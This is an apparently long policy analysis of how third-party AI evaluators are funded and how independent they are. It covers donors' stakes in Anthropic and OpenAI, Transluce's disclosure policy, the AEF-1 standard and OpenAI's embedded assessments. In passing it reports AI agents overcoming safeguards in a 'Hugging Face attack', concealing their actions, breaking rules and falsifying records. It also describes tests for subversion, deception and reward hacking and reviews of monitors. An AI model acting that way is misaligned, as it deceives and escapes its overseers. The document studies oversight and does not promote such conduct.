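The figure is sensitive to pay. AVERI is a think tank, whereas evaluators have to compete with developers' salaries to hire testers. If each employee cost twice as much, the total would be about $44 million. METR's appeal for about $5 million per main line of work suggests a total in between, since six teams of that size, one for each company, would cost about $30 million.

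At $26 million to $44 million a year, the programme would cost less than 5% of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. The unconditional part of Resolution's grant would cover it for two and a half to four years. Even the lower figure would take up most of SFF's AI safety giving for a year.

Coefficient could pay for the whole programme, and staff would probably be harder to find than money, for the foundations as well as the evaluators. Muehlhauser says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient fails to fill such a post, the money usually goes unspent for another year. Alexander replied that he could name five organisations, including METR, that could each put another $10 million to good use immediately. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why good ones might still lack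 money. One was that some are trying to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other sources is scarcer.

### The donors' ties to AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit arm in 2017 and later acquired a stake in Anthropic. By November 2025 they had moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Anthropic has since listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the $500 million figure is out of date unless the vehicle has sold the stake. Their original fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which also trains advanced models.

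Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic himself, Fortune (2025) reported. The encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving* lists him as one of Coefficient's five board members, alongside Moskovitz, Tuna, Berger and Divesh Makan. An evaluator that reviews Anthropic's models and relies on Coefficient's grants would therefore have an Anthropic employee on its funder's board. By METR's reasonable-outsider test, this looks like a conflict of interest even if Karnofsky takes no part in decisions about the evaluator.

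Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki estimates his stake at $2 billion to $6 billion or more. The estimate predates the share listing, but even its lower end is more than 50 times the size of SFF's 2025 round.

AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former staff of the leading AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, and an employee who pays for outside scrutiny of an employer is unlikely to press for leniency. METR still refuses such gifts. AVERI has less reason to refuse them because it does not test models, but if developers and governments adopt its standards, it will influence the tests that others carry out. Its other funders include Coefficient and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own standards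 and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them.

### Forty billion dollars a year, if the shares hold up

Gifts from AI companies' founders and staff have so far been small next to what Coefficient gives, but that could change soon. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. Berger used this reasoning when he told Smith to expect around $40 billion a year, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The money would go to every kind of cause, but roughly 0.07% to 0.12% of it would pay for the review programme in the example, depending on the estimate of staff costs.

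By late November, Anthropic had listed but OpenAI had not. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The first trade was at $111.50, but the price had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) reported that it fell another 8% the following day, to about $75.

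Such movements could force an evaluator to cut staff. If a donor promised the review programme 310,000 Anthropic shares a year, the gift would be worth $25.7 million at the offer price, almost exactly the programme's cost at the lower estimate. At $75 a share, it would be worth about $23.3 million, and the programme would have to cut five of its 40 staff. At half the offer price, it would be worth $12.9 million, and the programme would have to cut 28 of the 40.

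Donors can soften this by promising dollars instead of shares, or by paying several years in advance. Neither method protects the next grant, because a donor who has lost half a fortune will probably promise less. The founders also cannot yet turn most of their wealth into cash. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, and Tangermann reports that they may sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter earnings. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion and noted that they can withdraw it. Anthropic's scheme to match its employees' donations, by up to three to one, also depends on the share price.

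Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That was an exaggeration when she wrote it in September, since most of Coefficient's money still came from Good Ventures, but it will become more accurate if the new donors give as much as Berger expects. Some recipients have added to the risk. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so a crash could reduce its savings just as its donors were cutting back. Epoch reasons that the gains will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense if the danger grows with the industry, but less sense if developers respond to a crash by cutting their safety teams and rushing to release models, because outside reviewers would then have less money when they were most needed.

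The field suddenly lost a large donor when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Bankman-Fried had supported several efforts to reduce risks from AI. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the proceeds from selling that stake went to repaying FTX's customers.

Share ownership also gives donors a reason to dislike bad news. If an evaluator published a finding that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, the founders' pledge would lose about $1.1 billion in value, more than 40 times the yearly cost of the programme at the lower estimate. Few donors would make that calculation consciously, and some would welcome the finding, but a donor with no AI shares would not have this conflict of interest.

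### The map of funders and evaluators

In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which maps the links between AI companies, charities, the billionaires behind them and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum, a group of twelve organisations, had just published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI and Longview. Bak-Coleman allows that a few members of the forum, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are exceptions.

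He then asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators it funded were supposed to inspect the oil industry. He doubts that putting a charity between the companies and the evaluators removes the influence, and argues that public trust matters as much as whether anyone has distorted a finding.

The map is good evidence that the ties exist and are common, but it can't show how they affect evaluators' findings. Bak-Coleman also cites Cochrane's review of drug trials, which did not look separately at studies funded by a charity whose donors held shares in the company. The oil analogy also leaves out the donors' beliefs. Moskovitz and Tuna were funding AI safety years before there was much money in AI, and they and Tallinn say they fear what the technology could do. Evaluators might exaggerate danger because of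 the donors' beliefs or play it down because of the donors' shares, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Both could happen at once if evaluators treated OpenAI's models as frightening and Anthropic's as comparatively safe. Comparing how the same evaluators judged both companies using the same methods would be a useful test.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have given their stakes to charity. This answers only part of his criticism. Moskovitz and Tuna cannot spend the donated Anthropic shares on themselves, but their charities will have more to give away if the shares rise, so the foundation still has an interest in Anthropic's success.

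A second reply is that foundations make grants at arm's length, leaving the recipient to decide what to test and publish. Good contracts, such as those with Epoch's rule on editorial independence, can secure this for the life of a grant. But Coefficient increasingly recruits an evaluator's founder and helps design the organisation, so it is not at arm's length when the evaluator starts, and it later decides whether to renew the grant. SFF comes closer to arm's length because its panel of recommenders changes.

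Berger offers a more practical defence. When Smith asked whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, he said that they clearly would not, that government institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Harris and Deb, who is a managing director at the philanthropic funder Omidyar Network, made a similar case in 2024, arguing that foundations could act while governments were still deliberating. This argument justifies taking the money now, since it is hard to dispute that a review with an imperfect funder is better than no review. It does not make the arrangement safe in the long run, because the lack of other funders is also what gives Coefficient so much power over its recipients.

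#### The dispute over the UN panel

A body created by governments can attract the same criticism. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts. On 21 September 2026, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

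The brief does not seem written to protect OpenAI. The panel concluded that OpenAI's agents overcame safeguards partly because people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. The panel also said it was not predicting a severe loss of control, and METR and Redwood had already published detailed evidence of agents breaking rules and falsifying records. Both facts count against a suspicion that the conclusion about training reflects alarm encouraged by donors concerned with worst-case outcomes.

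The panel was badly prepared for the accusation. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's founding text left its rules of procedure unsettled, whereas the UN's climate panel has rules on conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as the panel's named funders but gives no amounts. Readers might have worried little about these ties if the panel had disclosed them with its brief instead of leaving a newspaper to find them.

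### Which dangers get tested

A donor who never interferes with findings still decides which subjects receive money. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research invited work on attacks against models, sophisticated misbehaviour by language models and ways of seeing what happens inside them. These subjects are all worth studying, but work on them is unlikely to reveal whether a model gives worse advice to poor people or helps scammers defraud old people. Harris and Deb list discrimination in criminal sentencing, health care, housing, lending and jobs among the harms AI already causes.

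Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it, although the same report names decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of harm. A review that looks only for dangerous tendencies inside a model could make the same mistake and miss a company's decision to release the model early or make it as hard as possible to stop using.

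Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for what voters and markets neglect. He told Smith that Coefficient took up AI safety when it seemed weird, because a small chance of an enormous outcome justified attention. Timing is another reason to spend part of the pre-release review budget on worst-case testing. Once people have downloaded a published model that can help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can take it back. Discrimination in lending depends heavily on how a particular bank uses a model, so a regulator can often investigate it better after release.

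This is a sound reason to test for catastrophes first, but not to test only for catastrophes. Evaluators can check before release whether a model will help with fraud or encourage a suicidal user, and those harms can reach many people before a regulator acts. A programme that relies on Coefficient cannot assume that someone else will pay for such tests, because there are few other funders. Coefficient has also closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for starting new organisations, so outside researchers have fewer chances to suggest a danger that the foundation has overlooked.

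## Transluce and the AEF-1 standard: accepting some developer-linked money and disclosing it

An evaluator can reduce its dependence on a few foundations by seeking donations from people at AI companies. METR refuses such gifts, but Transluce accepts them and publishes their share of its income, which was 38% in 2025. Transluce is a US non-profit that evaluates models, investigates incidents and builds software for studying how AI agents behave.

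Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. Both Transluce's policy and AEF-1 prohibit a few arrangements and rely largely on disclosure for the rest.

### Transluce's policy, clause by clause

Transluce does not accept money that would give a funder editorial control over its work or put any area of research off limits. This rule is the first clause of its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, and it applies to foundations as well as companies. A donor can still influence what Transluce studies by offering to pay for one project and not another.

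The second clause allows Transluce to take money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations or products. Each year, Transluce must publish the share of its revenue that comes from these sources, but there is no maximum. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees supplied 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings, and neither company supplied any.

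If a developer pays for an evaluation, Transluce will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer uses the result to satisfy a regulator. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by early November, so the rule had not yet been tested. Transluce may also accept free computing, as METR does, and discloses it in the research that used it.

The third clause covers staff, board members and contractors. Anyone who works on an evaluation meant to provide public accountability must report possible conflicts of interest. Transluce removes people from evaluations of a developer's models if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. For other conflicts, it may instead check the person's work more closely. The policy does not define "significant", so Transluce has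 to judge each case. When it publishes findings, it also states whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

Under the fourth clause, Transluce holds no shares in AI developers or other assets tied directly to their value. A fall in AI shares could therefore hurt its donors, but it would not shrink Transluce's savings the way it could shrink Epoch AI's.

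The definitions at the end determine what the 38% includes. The OpenAI Foundation counts as a developer, so OpenAI could not hide a payment by sending it through the foundation. But donors count as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. An engineer who left Anthropic in March, then sold Anthropic shares and donated a million dollars of the proceeds in April, would count as an ordinary donor, as would a foundation that owned Anthropic shares. The 38% is therefore a minimum for money linked to developers. Anthropic's stock-market listing will probably make such cases more common, as more people leave the company with shares they can sell.

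### What happens if the donors leave

Anthropic wants evaluators that do not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Losing a third of its income would hurt Transluce just as much whoever had supplied it, although Transluce could argue that it qualifies because the money came from individuals and not from Anthropic.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Transluce had an annual income of $10 million, from the same sources and in the same proportions as in 2025, and 20 staff who each cost $500,000 a year including overheads. Anthropic's employees would give $3.2 million, OpenAI's $600,000 and everyone else $6.2 million. If Transluce published a report that made both companies look reckless, and all of their employees stopped giving, the remaining $6.2 million would pay for 12 staff, so Transluce would have to dismiss eight. If only Anthropic's employees stopped giving, it would have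 to dismiss seven.

A reserve of six months' spending, or $5 million, would cover the missing $3.8 million a year for nearly 16 months, giving Transluce time to find other donors. Transluce could also cap the money it accepts or spends from any one company's employees, for example at 10% of its spending. The table compares these options.

| Arrangement | Staff before | Staff after both groups of donors leave |
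|---|---|---|
| No reserve and no cap | 20 | 12 |
| Six-month reserve | 20 | 20 for nearly 16 months, then 12 |
| 10% cap, with no new donors | 15 | 12 |
| 10% cap, with other donors making up the difference | 20 | 16 |
| Transluce accepts all gifts but spends only up to the cap, and has saved the rest for a year | 15 | 15 for nearly two years, then 12 |

If Transluce capped developer-linked money without finding new donors, it would have five fewer staff than without a cap, and it would still drop to 12 if the developer-linked donors left. But the people writing a critical report would risk three jobs instead of eight. If other donors are scarce, saving the money above the cap looks like the best compromise, since Transluce would keep all the money and nobody could take the savings back. It would still have five fewer staff from the start.

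Transluce's policy includes neither a cap nor a rule on reserves. A cap would have to cover each company's employees as a group, because one report could offend many of them at once. Transluce also does not say how many people gave the 32%, which matters because a single donor might stop giving after one argument, while fifty probably would not all stop for the same reason, although a crash in Anthropic's share price would affect them all.

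These donors might not react to criticism, and some may even give because they want outsiders to examine their employer. Transluce has already evaluated models from the companies its donors work for. In August 2026, it published an evaluation of how 77 versions of AI models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, respond to people in a mental health crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better than older ones when a user was obviously in crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide.

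These findings were too mixed to show much about whether the donors would tolerate criticism. Transluce cannot publish its full 2026 revenue shares until the year is over, and even then a fall in employees' gifts could have other causes. The companies had also helped with the research. OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about how real users talk to their models about mental health, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that evaluators usually test. Transluce could therefore have lost data as well as donations if the reaction to the report had been hostile.

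### What AEF-1 requires

The forum's founding members included METR, RAND, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Evaluators thus wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, although the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

Under AEF-1, the developer of the system under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, a requirement Transluce's policy is meant to satisfy, and must disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators must also withdraw if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

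In Adan and colleagues' summary of the conditions on access and resources, an evaluator must at least be able to send the model any query it likes, and ideally should be able to examine the model's internals. It also needs enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to run new tests based on earlier results. For publication, the main protection is that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The evaluator must also be open about its methods.

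The standard comes with a checklist that the evaluator completes for each evaluation. It covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR included a completed checklist in its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The answers are only as reliable as the evaluator, but they give readers a short list of specific statements, any of which could embarrass the evaluator if false.

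#### Stricter terms for evaluators inside companies

The forum asked for more in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, a direct line to the board, and funding that continues after an unflattering finding. It would let developers redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

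METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research did not meet the terms on redaction, because Anthropic's redaction rights were much broader than the letter's list. Anthropic said it made its cuts because the material could help other developers progress faster, a reason that would probably count as protecting intellectual property. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

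The letter may also be stricter than Transluce's own policy. It does not prohibit developers from paying for evaluations, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but it says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Transluce's policy would allow it to sell its software to those companies. If Transluce, which has a pilot at OpenAI, made a large sale there, it would comply with its own policy but probably not with the letter.

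### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

After Bak-Coleman published his map of funders, people involved in the forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes that other fields closed long ago. He complained that it runs to about 19 pages, while the equivalent policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one, and that its 39 references include almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest.

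Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from a charity belonging to an investor in the company, and negotiates a job at the company while testing its model. He says that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. He may be right, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and an honest evaluator would disclose at least the job negotiations under it. So his criticisms matter most if evaluators answer the specific questions and neglect the general requirement.

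#### Past jobs and job offers

The employment question covers only people who work for a developer or its direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer "no". By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS counts any interest that existed in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

Someone who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. As Bak-Coleman points out, METR still answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, so the checklist didn't reveal the conflict, but METR voluntarily disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report.

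The talks mattered because the evidence left a lot of room for judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and different choices in one part of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic could have favoured a figure within that range that suited the company without writing anything false. It is less clear which figure that would have been, since Anthropic was about to list its shares, and rapid progress might have attracted investors but alarmed regulators. Readers could not work out the correct figure themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

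METR could have taken this person off the project, but the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. If the person worked full time, removing them would have cut the team by about 40%. A replacement with the same skills might also have been hard to find.

Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. A researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to METR is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits his previous job. A co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation had earlier consulted for OpenAI, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce evaluated. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so any work on its release would fall within PNAS's 48 months. Neither example shows that the person's judgement was biased. But METR disclosed the job talks in November and left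 the earlier job off its checklist in May, which suggests that a general duty to disclose is not enough and that AEF-1 should include a specific question about past jobs.

#### Investments by a competitor

AEF-1 prohibits "the system provider", meaning the developer of the system under test, from controlling the evaluator. Read literally, this would allow Anthropic to control an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake Anthropic held in it.

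A milder version of this may already exist. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake. If it does, one of Goodfire's investors would benefit from a report that damaged OpenAI. Goodfire may also want more work from OpenAI, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

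A ban on control by competitors would probably not affect Goodfire, because an investor can own part of a company without controlling it. The September letter goes further than AEF-1 and says that no AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It is unclear whether a small stake counts as owning. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a more useful rule for the experts who write their treatment guidelines. A tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline discusses. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could run tests at OpenAI and explain the results, but somebody else would have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

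#### Family and friends

AEF-1's rule on shares also covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant. It does not specifically cover siblings, parents or close friends, which is why the evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example gives his shares to his sister. Transluce's recusal rule also covers only spouses, partners and dependants, but its staff must report other potential conflicts too.

METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties goes beyond the rule on shares, but it doesn't say who the people are, how close they are or which evaluations they worked on. AEF-1 could draw on Gyges's comparison with accountants and include a question about whether anyone on the team lives with, is related to or has recently dated an employee of the developer. A single yes or no for the whole team would give readers more information than METR's general statement while keeping the staff's personal lives mostly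 private.

#### Access to the next model

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot prevent a developer from using future access as leverage. He imagines an evaluator who worries that the company will not invite him back unless his report is glowing. This leverage does not require financial or organisational control, so a developer could comply with AEF-1 and still reward a mild report with another invitation. METR has admitted that a similar concern affected the drafting of its OpenAI report.

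AEF-1 applies to only one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues would also ask whether an evaluator can continue its work from one model to the next and run hostile tests without endangering its access. The September letter does call for protection from retaliation, but its examples are lawsuits and lost funding, not being left out of the next evaluation. A contract guaranteeing access to a developer's next three models would help, as would a law requiring developers to admit evaluators. Adding a line to the checklist would only disclose the pressure on evaluators.

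#### Donors' shares in AI companies

The last criticism is that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in the companies under review. The passages that Bak-Coleman quotes from AEF-1 would not prevent this, because they cover only the evaluator, its staff, the developer and the developer's competitors. A foundation with a billion dollars in Anthropic shares could pay for a review of Anthropic's model, and the evaluator could apparently still satisfy all of those passages.

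Transluce discloses more than this about gifts from developers' employees, but not about donors' investments. The published share would therefore include a $500 gift from a junior programmer at OpenAI but not a $5 million gift from an early investor in Anthropic. Transluce could correct this by asking every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income to declare any large holdings in AI developers. Some donors might refuse, and Transluce would then have to decide whether to accept their money without that information.

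### What disclosure can and cannot repair

Charnock and colleagues say that disclosing conflicts makes potential sources of bias easier to see and manage. But someone has to manage them. At a medical journal, an editor who does not work for the author reads the disclosure and can ask for more information or reject the paper. The heart associations can stop a conflicted expert from voting. METR and Transluce publish on their own websites, so each decides which of its ties matter and what to do about them. The forum could appoint an outside person to make these decisions for its members. In its September letter, the forum says conditions like those in AEF-1 should be enforced and calls for "far more work".

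Even with an outside referee, disclosure would not bring back donors who had left or restore evidence that a developer had redacted. It also shows that a finding may be biased, but not by how much. For example, a reader who knows that 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees cannot work out how many points to deduct from Claude's score.

Experience in medicine suggests that disclosure is most useful when it is routine. Company-sponsored trials that named their sponsors still favoured the sponsors' products, but the disclosures let Cochrane's reviewers sort thousands of trials by sponsor and measure how much the results differed. If AI evaluators recorded their funders, past jobs and investors in the same way for every model, researchers could eventually check whether evaluators with Anthropic money judge Claude more gently than others do. That would require several evaluators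 with different funders to test the same models by similar methods, and so far there are too few such evaluators.

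## OpenAI's embedded assessments: outside reviewers on the company's terms

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. METR's policy is to refuse fees from developers, and Transluce is taking none for this work. But OpenAI still decides whom to admit and what they see, and it can ask for cuts to what they publish.

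The assessments start earlier than an ordinary pre-release review and cover models during training and while OpenAI uses them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch, when a misaligned model might already have tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to a model. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack.

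### The four agreements

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward it.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. This design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims. This approach lets readers see which claims the evaluators failed to settle.

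METR's first assessment will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will use transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model to search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

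Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will assess how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs.

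Goodfire's researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI find faults. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire may still hope for another offer.

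#### Who pays

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. It is also giving Apollo the tools and computing for its tests. It is less clear whether Apollo or Goodfire is taking a fee. OpenAI has a standing policy of offering all outside assessors compensation, and Goodfire's investors would presumably expect it to charge.

If OpenAI doesn't pay for Apollo's staff, somebody else has to. Six people working for four months adds up to two person-years. At the cost per employee in AVERI's budget, that comes to about $930,000, or nearly $1.9 million if competing with developers' salaries doubles the cost.

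### Conditions that apply even without a fee

OpenAI's first source of control is the scope of each assessment, which falls under choice of question. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the training run the agreement covers. If the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR could miss it even if its work were excellent.

OpenAI chooses the evaluator and must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts. It may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to run background checks on outsiders who will see its unreleased models, but the conflict-of-interest check is more awkward because it lets the company judge whether its own reviewers are impartial. If Transluce hired someone who had left OpenAI after a dispute over safety, OpenAI could fairly call that a conflict, and the assessment would lose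 a reviewer who knew where to look for problems.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides each request. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern therefore cannot count on raising it with Apollo in private. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, and whatever its reasons, their former colleagues may now be more cautious.

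#### Limits on publication

Most of the remaining conditions affect publication. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Apollo's terms are usefully narrower in one respect, because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, an unfavourable finding may be hard to separate from the confidential evidence for it, so the report could state a conclusion that readers cannot check.

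Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the most serious restriction for anyone interested in the dangers of unreleased models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face agents, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The ban appears to end once OpenAI releases the model, so OpenAI's launch schedule would determine when, if ever, the public could read the finding.

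Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. If those records were outside its agreed access, Apollo would need either more access or a formal statement, and OpenAI decides on both. The rule does protect against error, since an engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts. It would be fairer if OpenAI had a fixed deadline to confirm or correct employees' statements.

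#### Appeals and the next invitation

If Transluce objects to a decision on access or redactions, it first raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly, so the committee can hear an objection that a manager has dismissed.

According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site, nine of the Foundation board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, although Transluce describes the committee as independent. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Directors who sit on both boards have duties to the charity and to the company's investors. An embarrassing report could bring these duties into conflict, a problem an outside arbitrator would not have.

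The fifth channel, renewal of money, works here through renewal of access instead. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore finish its first report at about the time it negotiates the second assessment, and may feel the pressure that METR admitted to in its Hugging Face report. METR could feel it again over its own second assessment. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming, so it too has a long relationship to protect.

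Assessors who spend months inside OpenAI are well placed to find a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods". A cooling-off period helps if it is long enough to make a job offer during the assessment worthless and covers OpenAI's approaches to assessors as well as their applications to OpenAI.

### What the evaluators got in return

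Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. It will say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say whether redactions made a meaningful difference. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and it can disclose if OpenAI refuses to attest to something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

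OpenAI's embedded assessments are a real improvement on what the company offered a year earlier. In contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, one clause treats both the terms of the agreement and the assessor's own work product as confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause could not have freely told readers which questions OpenAI had refused to let it investigate.

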